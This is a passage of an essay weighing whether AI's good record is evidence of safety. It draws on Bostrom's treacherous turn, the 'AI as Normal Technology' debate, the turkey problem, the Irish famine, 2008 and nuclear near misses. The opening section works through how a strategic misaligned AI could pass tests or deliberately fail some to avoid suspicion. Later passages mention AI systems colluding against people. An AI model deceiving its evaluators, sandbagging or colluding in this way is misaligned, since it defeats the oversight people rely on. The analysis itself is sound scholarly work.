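If bad systems are clumsy, passing the tests lowers our suspicion from 10% to about 0.1%. If they are strategic, good behaviour makes us slightly *more* suspicious, because the tests have removed 361 sound systems that made innocent mistakes and no strategic ones. A strategic system could avoid this rise in suspicion by deliberately failing one test in twenty, and we would then learn nothing from the results. Bostrom's passage includes a similar trick, in which an AI malfunctions in a way that leads engineers to trust its successor.

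In practice we would not know which type of bad system to expect. If half the bad systems were clumsy and half strategic, ten passes would lower our suspicion only from 10% to about 8.5%. Nearly all the remaining suspicion would be of strategic systems, which are more dangerous.

Ten passes raise the odds that a system is bad and strategic by a factor of only about 1.7, so someone who started with a probability of 0.1% would end with less than 0.2%. The example therefore does not show that a well-behaved AI is dangerous. The starting probability has to come from somewhere else, such as an argument about how developers train these systems.

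The assumption that the system always passes is also demanding. The system would have to recognise every test, never slip, and hide its aims from researchers who can examine its internal workings. A system that slips on one test in ten is more likely than not to be caught within ten tests. Developers might also meet clumsy bad systems before any strategic ones, and learn from them. Sceptics of Bostrom's story point out that today's language models can do a wide range of tasks and mostly do what people ask, with no sign of a long-term plot. The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 were clumsy enough for people to notice, but people would not have noticed any that hid their misbehaviour well.

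### Is "technology" too broad a category?

An optimist might feel that no chain of argument about AI should outweigh two centuries in which technology has mostly done good. Some people who worry about AI call this a "bucket error", Anna Salamon's term for treating separate things as one. Her example is a child who misspells a word and bursts into tears because she thinks being a writer and spelling correctly are the same thing.

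On this view, "technology" is a category that includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses. Most of these extend what somebody can do, but that does not help much in predicting whether the next technology will be good. Optimists also tend to put chemical weapons and nuclear bombs in a separate category, "weapons", which makes technology's record look better. A mind more intelligent than ours could go in that category too, or in "alien minds", and each would suggest a different forecast. It would be better to study how AI works and how it might do harm.

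People who defend the broad category reply that a rule of thumb can be useful even if it has exceptions. Most of us think lying is wrong and want a strong reason before telling a lie, though we accept that it may sometimes be right. "Technology is good" can likewise be a default that strong evidence can override. This default may also correct a bias, since many people distrust new inventions while happily using those of the previous decade. The broad category also contains many known cases, whereas nobody has ever observed an alien mind.

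Defenders of the default don't think the evidence about AI is strong enough to override it. They have not seen a good argument that companies with ordinary commercial incentives would produce AI with disastrous aims, so they reject the claim that developers will have too little control.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would let evidence about AI outweigh the general record. They dispute how strong that evidence has to be and whether it already exists. The default also concerns only the most likely result, while policy has to consider the others. Someone could think that AI has a 90% chance of being the best technology ever and still find the remaining 10% far too risky. For this reason, some defenders of the default support careful regulation and more safety research.

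### Optimists who doubt that superintelligence will come

Many people who sound optimistic about AI simply reject the argument's first premise. In *What the AI debate is really about*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024) observes that most opponents of the "doomers" doubt that superintelligence is coming, rather than being optimistic about it. Some expect an AI bubble to burst. Others like the technology industry and look forward to new start-ups, but they argue about AI the same way they argued about cryptocurrency and social media. Many of these opponents have no particular opinion on whether a superintelligence would be friendly.

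Yglesias based this on months of reading and conversation, not a survey, so it is hard to say how many people it describes. But if it is broadly right, much of the optimism about AI rests on doubt that superintelligence is possible. That optimism would not reassure anyone who came to believe it was possible, because it gives no reason to think superintelligence would be safe.

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and say that people could stop it. Swoboda and colleagues collect several examples. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the advice "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI would need people to supply it with energy and chips until the whole economy ran automatically, so it would have reason to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't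 simply notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

Richards and Schmidt reject the premise that a superintelligence would get its way. Swoboda and colleagues find this unconvincing because it underestimates what a superintelligence could do, such as earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, or impersonate them. Pinker's advice concerns an earlier stage, when people still have control, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with it. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they think humanity can do this.

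### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising, but they think "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They think what matters is how much power an AI has to change the world. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think AI should be compared with people who use AI.

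On that comparison, they expect AI to far outperform humans in only a few areas, such as chess, where its speed is decisive. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and they think the best human teams are already close to that limit.

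Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loss of control as happening in two steps. An AI's capabilities give it power, and it then uses that power against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step is unavoidable, so they concentrate on giving the AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They therefore most directly reject the premise that a highly capable AI would get its way. They also doubt that people would have only one chance to get it right.

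Part of their confidence comes from how slowly people adopt new technology where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminals or insurance customers. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Even popular AI tools can take up little of people's time. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The real world also limits how quickly AI systems can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than twenty years to improve through a similar cycle of practice, because a crash on the road can kill someone.

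Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary engineering offers many ways to control an AI without relying on its good intentions. A company can limit an AI agent to the files and tools it needs for its task, as security engineers already do with people and programs. It can monitor the agent, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges use to stop trading in a crash. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since customers won't pay for AI that keeps making mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo, which was cautious, took the lead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down after losing its licence. They admit that the market worked less well for social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a particular product.

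Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears about bad aims by arguing that organisations test a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This testing would work well against a clumsy system but would not stop a strategic one, which would pay for the paperclips. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout an AI's use. Developers can inspect the AI's internal workings, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and protect banks, laboratories and power grids so that a failure at one point does not lead to disaster. Their argument in effect assumes that no deceptive system would pass every test.

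"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI's aims lead to disaster, a "speculative" risk because we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research might tell us. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers said in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. In contrast, the paper attributes the uncertainty in a forecast of nuclear war to the unpredictability of events, which further study is unlikely to remove.

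This affects what governments should do. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, those limits would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer "resilience", which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of harm.

### The AI Futures Project's rebuttal

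The AI Futures Project published a detailed reply in 2025. The research group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without anyone's permission, and one study found that 76% of them had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. The group also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X briefly took it down, and soon millions of people were asking it questions again.

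Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures count people who use AI for anything at all. Much of doctors' use is for routine work such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Two surveys from 2024 are not enough to determine how fast doctors will come to rely on AI, but they show that "adoption" can mean very different things.

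The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI, so the dispute about doctors matters less than it might seem. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own products. If they use AI to do AI research, they could enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The Project expects this to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 reply. It argues that gradual progress can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but steep. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which the Project considers a serious gap.

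The Project also questions their limits on AI's abilities. Self-driving cars took decades to learn to drive, but teenagers learn in a few months, so the slow pace may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience. The Project sees no reason why forecasting or persuasion should reach its limit at the level of the best humans, since new methods and exceptional people have repeatedly raised that level. To the objection that "intelligence" is too vague to compare, it replies that we may argue about whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but nobody doubts that he was smarter than a tree shrew.

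The Project accepts that ordinary safeguards are valuable for controlling AI that is close to human level. Beyond that, it compares them to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals, but a determined intelligence agency will find another way in. Spy agencies don't rely on computer security alone, and also try to make sure their staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the defenders will have powerful AI too. The Project worries that both sides' AI systems might have bad aims and might make a deal at people's expense. That possibility makes the AI's aims important again, which Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped to avoid.

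The Project is most persuasive about speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%, so it is hard to see why only the risk from AI counts as speculative. The Project also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of the debate about COVID-19 in early March 2020. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen, even if they could not say what would prevent this one. Base-raters are usually right, but they were wrong that time. Their mistake shows that uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to act as if there were none, though it does not show that AI will be another such case.

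*AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes the related objection that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, because a technology could spread at a familiar pace and still do something that no earlier one could.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the Project's reply mostly fails to address their argument. The Project treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement, but they had barely discussed it, because they do not expect it to produce superintelligence. They argue that however much an AI improves its own design, it will still face external limits, such as the need for experiments, permission and people's cooperation. The Project anticipated this argument and replied that a superintelligence could help to remove some of these limits, for example by influencing the officials who impose them. In September 2025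 Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if researchers did achieve it.

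## Gains that ended in sudden loss: the fed turkey, Irish potatoes and the banks of 2008

Trusting AI because earlier technologies turned out well is a case of induction, which means reasoning from past cases to a new one. Philosophers have argued about what justifies induction since David Hume raised the problem in 1739. The best-known warning against relying on it too heavily is the story of the turkey and the farmer.

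Hume's own example was bread, which has nourished us before, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, his 1748 version of the argument, Hume asks what reasoning takes us from past loaves to the next one. Pure logic cannot, because a familiar-looking loaf could poison us without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. However regular events have been, he writes, "that alone, without some new argument or inference, proves not" that they will stay regular. Hume thought our expectation comes from habit, as Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*.

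Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but his doubt about induction applies equally to every forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on past experience when they predict what training will do to an AI's aims, just as optimists do when they point to vaccines. Hume's doubt gives no reason to trust one side more than the other. To choose between them, we need a way to tell good inductions from bad ones.

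In *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day and finally wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken, which had only a rough rule to go on, would have benefited from a more refined view of nature's regularities. By a more refined view, he meant replacing rough rules, which have exceptions, with more general laws that explain the exceptions. For example, "unsupported objects fall" is a rough rule because balloons rise, whereas the laws of motion and gravity explain both the falling stone and the rising balloon.

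The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb turned the chicken into a Thanksgiving turkey in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, each meal strengthens the bird's belief that people are looking after its interests. Its confidence is therefore highest the day before they kill it, when it is in the most danger. A year later, in *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb had the turkey eat for 1,000 days.

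### The turkey's arithmetic

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident such a record should make us. Suppose the farmer feeds the turkey with the same unknown probability *p* each day, and that each day is independent of the others. The turkey knows nothing about *p*, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* good days in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* good days in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

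chance of *m* more good days after *n* good days = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 meals, the chance of another is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, but the chance of 1,000 more is 1,001/2,001, or about one half.

| Days fed so far | Chance of food tomorrow | Chance of food for as many days again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 52.4% |
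| 100 | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

So even if the turkey's assumptions were right, its long record would justify confidence only about the near future. If we treat the past two centuries of technology as 200 good years, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that next year will be good too, but only about a 50% chance of another two good centuries. Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, rests on similar arithmetic.

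In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident. The same formula gives the sun only an even chance of rising every day for the next 5,000 years, which no astronomer would accept. Counting past days makes us underestimate the chance of another sunrise and overestimate the chance that the turkey will be fed again. To correct either estimate, we need to know what causes the sun to rise or the farmer to feed the turkey.

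The turkey's mistake is to assume that every day comes from the same process. Statisticians call a weaker version of this assumption exchangeability, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. This is reasonable when someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back, since white then black is as likely as black then white. But a farmer feeds a turkey until it is heavy enough and then kills it, so the bad day always comes last. Laplace similarly warned that if someone changes the coin before every throw, we can learn nothing about the next throw from the earlier ones.

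A better-informed turkey might consider that it lives either in a sanctuary, where people will feed it until it dies of old age, or on a farm that sells turkeys at Thanksgiving. Suppose it starts by giving the farm a probability of 20%. Either place would feed it 1,000 meals in a row, so after 1,000 meals the probability is still 20%. To change it, the turkey needs evidence that would differ between the two places, such as what happened to last year's flock. The same reasoning applies to an AI waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn.

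In his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*, David Deutsch imagined that the farmer starts bringing Russell's chickens more food than before. This is good news if the farmer is kind, but if he is fattening them for slaughter, they have little time left. The chickens cannot extend the trend at all without some explanation of it, and the explanation determines what they should predict. On Deutsch's account, the chicken's mistake was a false theory about why the man fed it.

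ralphburton1, who compared Andreessen to a turkey, uses copper to make a similar point. We expect a new piece of copper to conduct electricity because we know what makes copper conduct, and we would expect it even if we had tested only a few pieces. The blogger presents this as Deutsch's account of how induction works. Deutsch's actual view is more radical. Like Popper, he thinks that people never get knowledge by induction at all.

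### Ireland before and after 1845

Nobody planned the Irish famine, but as in the turkey's story, the food that kept people alive also put them at risk.

Potatoes came from South America, and European farmers widely adopted them as a field crop around 1700. In eighteenth-century England, half an acre of potatoes could supply enough energy for two adults and three young children, while wheat, barley or oats would have required about an acre and a half. Potatoes also contain almost every vitamin people need, so a family could stay healthy on potatoes and milk.

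Nunn and Qian, in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (2011), estimated the potato's effect on population by comparing countries with soil and climate that suited the crop to countries without them, before and after it arrived. Population grew faster in the suitable countries after the potato's arrival. By their most cautious estimate, the potato accounts for about a quarter of the population growth in the Eastern Hemisphere between 1700 and 1900. Potatoes grew mostly in Europe, where the population was also growing for other reasons, so the method might overstate their effect. Villalobos and Sevilla (2022), in *Potatoes*, ran several tests for this problem and concluded that the share was between a sixth and a quarter.

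Ireland depended on the potato more than anywhere else in Europe did. Its population rose from about 5 million around 1800 to 8.2 million in 1841 (Ó Gráda 2018, *The Next World and the New World*). The economic historian Joel Mokyr compared Irish counties and found that growing potatoes had raised population growth. He found no sign that people had turned to potatoes because their numbers were already rising.

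By 1845 about three million people, roughly the poorest third of the country, ate almost nothing but potatoes. A man ate four or five kilos a day. Ó Gráda notes in *Ireland's Great Famine* that these people were healthier and lived longer than the poor elsewhere in Europe. But if the harvest failed, they could not switch to a cheaper food, as people who live on bread can, because no food in Ireland was cheaper than potatoes.

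Potato blight reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop, nearly all of the next year's and most of the crop in 1848. About a million people died, or one in eight. Mokyr's *Why Ireland Starved* puts the toll at a million and a half. Nobody can know the exact number, because Ireland did not register deaths and in many homes nobody survived to report them. Hundreds of thousands emigrated, and the island's population has still not returned to its 1841 level.

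No study of past Irish harvests could have predicted the blight. The potato crop had partly failed several times before, but never on this scale. The organism that caused the blight was new to Europe, though it had appeared in the United States two years earlier. But Ireland's dependence on potatoes was easy to see. In February 1845, months before the blight arrived, a royal commission under the Earl of Devon reported that in many districts labourers had only potatoes to eat and only water to drink. A reader of that report could have foreseen that a general failure of the potato crop would be disastrous, without knowing what might cause it or when.

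The authorities also had some warning. The first bad harvest caused hardship but few extra deaths, and people began to starve to death only in the autumn of 1846. The government then employed 700,000 people on public works, but the wages were too low and many of the neediest got no work. In early 1847 soup kitchens fed three million people a day, and deaths seemed to fall. That summer food prices dropped, and the government decided that local taxpayers could deal with the rest of the famine, which lasted several more years. Some British politicians believed that God had sent the blight to cure Ireland of overpopulation. The blight also killed people in the Low Countries and Germany, but far fewer, because the poor there also ate other foods.

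It is less clear how far the earlier gains caused the disaster. William Monsell, an Irish landlord, told a parliamentary committee in 1847 that the potato had created Ireland's population, which could not exist without it. Potatoes had certainly increased the number of people at risk. But Ó Gráda and a colleague calculated that if the population had stayed at 5 million, 34.8% of people would still have lived in the worst class of housing, compared with the actual 36%. Population growth therefore explains little of the poverty that left people with nothing else to eat.

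### The calm before 2008

From the mid-1980s, economic growth and inflation in the United States fluctuated much less than before. Economists called this the Great Moderation. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, made the phrase famous in a 2004 speech that gave much of the credit to better monetary policy. Four years later, when Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, the banking system came close to collapse. Taleb describes him as a turkey in charge of the world economy.

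This is a little unfair to Bernanke, who had asked what was producing the calm, which the turkey never did. He considered changes in the structure of the economy, better policy and good luck, and said that if the answer was mainly luck, there was no particular reason to expect the calm to last. His explanation may have been partly right about inflation, but it left out how much banks were borrowing, which turned out to matter more. Taleb complains that economists can always find a plausible story for a stable period after the fact. An explanation can therefore mislead as badly as a count of good days if it is about the wrong part of the system.

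The calm encouraged the borrowing. A bank that holds $100 of loans, funded with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money, has nothing left if the loans lose 10% of their value. After several quiet years, a risk model that uses recent prices will show less danger, so the bank's managers may feel safe with only $4 of its own money. Each of those dollars now supports two and a half times as many loans and earns more in a good year, but a 4% loss would ruin the bank. In 2007 the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every dollar of its own, so a loss of little more than 3% would have wiped it out. The economist Hyman Minsky had argued for decades that long periods of stability lead people to borrow in this way.

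In such markets, a short record can leave out almost everything that matters. Taleb found that a single day, when the European system of fixed exchange rates broke down, accounted for about 99% of the variation over twenty years in a portfolio linked to British interest rates. He also estimates that it takes at least 15,000 days of data to work out the frequency of an event that happens once every 5,000 days. A friend of his bought risky mortgage loans with borrowed money because thirty years of history had supposedly shown that the trade was safe.

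Some people saw the danger. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the central bankers' annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He pointed out that fund managers collected bonuses in good years and did not have to repay them in bad ones, which tempted them to take risks that made a little money most of the time and very occasionally lost a fortune. He warned that banks might stop trusting one another enough to lend, and that a full financial crisis could follow. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference that Rajan's premise was misguided. Lending between banks began to seize up two years later, and Lehman failed in September 2008.

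Somebody predicts a crash in most years, and central bankers cannot act on every warning. But Rajan described a mechanism that others could check by looking at how banks paid their staff and what they did with the risk. He gave no date, but regulators did not need one to make banks hold more of their own money.

Taleb claims that banks lost over $1 trillion in the crisis, more than they had earned in their entire history. That is hard to believe, since American banks alone were making more than $100 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Millions of people lost jobs or homes, but most of the gains of the previous decades survived. The world economy was growing again by 2010, partly because governments and central banks could rescue the banks from outside.

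### How well the analogy fits AI

The turkey's story is a good objection to optimism based only on AI's record. We can't tell from the record alone whether AI systems have been useful so far because developers have learned how to give them good aims, or only because the systems have been too weak to do much harm. Each new generation of AI is also partly like a new coin in Laplace's comparison, but developers reuse enough of their methods that earlier generations still provide some evidence about it.

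Unlike the turkey, which could only count its meals, AI researchers can study how a system learned, test it in unusual situations, examine its internal workings and debate what they find. They may still reach the wrong answer, or reach the right one and find that nobody acts on it. Economists in 2004 explained the calm economy with a theory that left out the main danger, and the Devon commission had described Ireland's dependence on potatoes before the blight.

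A bigger weakness is that listeners know the farmer will kill the turkey for Thanksgiving, so they know from the start that the turkey is wrong. A pet dog whose owner has fed it for 1,000 days has the same record, but if it took Hume's argument as a reason to fear its owner, it would seem to be worrying needlessly. We can't tell from the feeding record which animal we resemble. People who fear superintelligence have to show separately that an AI is likely to have both bad aims and the power to act on them, which is what their critics dispute. They can reply that they tell the story only to stop others from treating a good record as proof of safety. That is a fair use of it, but the probability of disaster then depends on their other arguments and could be very low.

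The fate of earlier turkeys was also better evidence than the turkey's own life. Farmers had killed nearly all of them for food, and a turkey that knew this would have worried from the first day. For technology, the wider record is mostly reassuring, because most earlier inventions turned out well. A pessimist has to argue that those inventions are the wrong comparison for AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and the turkey example doesn't support that argument.

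Nobody planned the potato blight or the bank failures of 2008 the way the farmer planned the turkey's death, and both fit a more modest worry about AI better than the fear of extinction. When a technology works, people come to depend on it and let the alternatives disappear. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on a few similar AI models, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once, much as blight spread through fields of nearly identical potatoes. This could happen even if the AI had no aims of its own. Taleb advised banks to keep spare capacity even when it looks wasteful. For AI, that might mean keeping staff who can still do the work and systems that run on different models.

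## Nuclear weapons: what decades without a catastrophe show

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Optimists about AI cite these 81 years as proof that people can live with a technology that could destroy their civilisation, while pessimists say that people were lucky.

### Von Neumann's question

In 1955, Fortune magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine their country in 1980. According to The Free Press, most expected a fabulous future. The exception was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

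In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe because it had room to spread. Faster machines mostly let people operate over larger areas, and expanding into new territory eased the strain. By 1955 the largest technologies affected the whole planet, so there was no room left to expand. He thought nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. In any earlier century, he wrote, such conditions would have led to war. He asked whether they would lead to war before 1980, but thought a firm answer would be presumptuous.

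Von Neumann did not think banning dangerous technologies would work. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that any attempt to separate them would probably break down within a decade. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and a world able to provide that would already have solved its international problems. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. He could recommend only patience, flexibility, intelligence and a long series of small, correct decisions.

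Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". Like the turkey, he was inferring future survival from past survival, though he offered this as a hope and not as proof.

In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, Rohit Krishnan argues that the following seventy years proved von Neumann wrong. The world's population roughly tripled, people grew richer, and deaths in wars involving states declined. But von Neumann had forecast a growing danger of catastrophe, not a catastrophe by 1980. His more definite predictions were about benefits, and several of those failed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be controlling the climate.

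### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him. Other accounts differ. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

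On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not launch a strike, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as real.

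Scientists have also misjudged the weapons themselves. Before the American test Castle Bravo in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. The actual figure was 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had wrongly assumed that only one would add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

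In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares the Castle Bravo mistake with an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere.

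We can learn more from near misses than from counting quiet years, but historians disagree about how near they were. Petrov's story is consistent with a 5% chance of war, but also with a 0.5% chance if several other people would also have had to make mistakes. If there were ten serious incidents, the chance of getting through all of them was about 60% if each had a 5% chance of leading to war, and about 95% if each had a 0.5% chance.

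### What 81 quiet years can rule out

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is *h*, and it stays the same every year, then

chance of 81 quiet years = (1 − *h*)⁸¹

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 22% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

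If the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 1%, there would be a 44% chance of going this long without one. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, we can reject yearly rates above about 3.6%, but not lower ones.

This record is enough to discredit the gloomiest forecasts. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that unless governments restricted nuclear arms, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Governments later agreed to some limits. But if the chance of war had been 90% in every decade, the odds against 81 years without one would have been more than 100 million to one.

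The record does much less to settle more moderate disagreements. Suppose an optimist thinks the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1% and a pessimist thinks it is 1%. Eighty-one years without one are about twice as likely if the optimist is right, so someone who found the two views equally plausible in 1945 should now favour the optimist by about two to one. That still leaves a lot of doubt about the next fifty years, for which the optimist's estimate implies a 5% chance of war and the pessimist's 39%.

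The yearly chance of a catastrophe has surely varied. If we take Kennedy's lower figure of one in three for 1962 and assume that every other year was safe, the chance of getting through the whole period was two thirds, the same as for 81 years with a yearly chance of 0.5%. But Kennedy's figure was a guess and may have been too high.

Optimists can also point to reasons the danger fell after 1962. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963. Their arsenals later shrank, and the world now has about 12,000 warheads, down from 70,000 in 1986.

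If this explanation is right, it justifies a lower estimate than we could get by counting years without a catastrophe. We can also see from it what could make the estimate wrong. Bostrom points out that if submarines had been easy to track, each side might have felt pressure to attack before the other did. Someone could still invent a way to track them.

### Why nobody finds an extinction in their own past

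A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it, so we can use the years without one since 1945 as evidence about the risk, much as we would use years without an earthquake. This is harder to do for extinction, because anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it hasn't, however dangerous the world is. Humanity's survival so far therefore seems to be very weak evidence that the world is safe.

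Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure this problem for natural disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. At the end, 500 planets have had no eruption, 50 have had one that people survived, and 450 have nobody left. Scientists on the 550 planets that still have people study the rocks, and they find signs of an eruption on only 9% of those planets. If they treat 9% as the true chance of an eruption, they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

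The underestimate grows as eruptions become deadlier. People would never find an eruption in their past that nobody could survive. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out. Their term for the disasters we could not have observed is the "anthropic shadow", where "anthropic" refers to the need for an observer.

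Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out important evidence. Besides the number of eruptions they found, the scientists know that their planet survived, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption every million years, and 10,000 calm ones, each with a one in eleven chance. People again have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven million years, the numbers are roughly as follows.

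| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still have people | 14 | 3,910 |
| Still have people, who find exactly one past eruption | 5 | 386 |

The average survivor on a dangerous planet finds one eruption in eleven million years, although the true rate is much higher. Ćirković and his co-authors describe this effect. But hardly any dangerous planets have survivors, so someone who finds one eruption is about 70 times more likely to live on a calm planet than on a dangerous one. On a calm planet, the true rate is also one in eleven million years. The two effects cancel out, so survivors can estimate the true rate directly from their history.

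Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She would have survived the end of life on Earth, so her own survival does not bias her evidence. She sees that life there has lasted and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts about its history. Thomas sees no reason for him to reach a different conclusion just because he could not have lived to see life on Earth end.

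Philosophers still disagree about whether our own existence should count as evidence in this way, and Thomas acknowledges that his assumptions here are controversial. Someone might object that we could only have found ourselves on a planet with survivors, so we shouldn't be impressed that ours has them. But this objection awkwardly implies that Jack and Jill could share everything they know about Earth and still have to disagree about its volcanoes.

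If Thomas is right, survival is good evidence of safety when a danger has existed for a long time, but much weaker evidence when the danger is new.

### Natural dangers and man-made ones

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's long survival to estimate the risk of extinction from all natural causes, including undiscovered ones. At a constant yearly rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million if the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if it had been 1 in 87,000.

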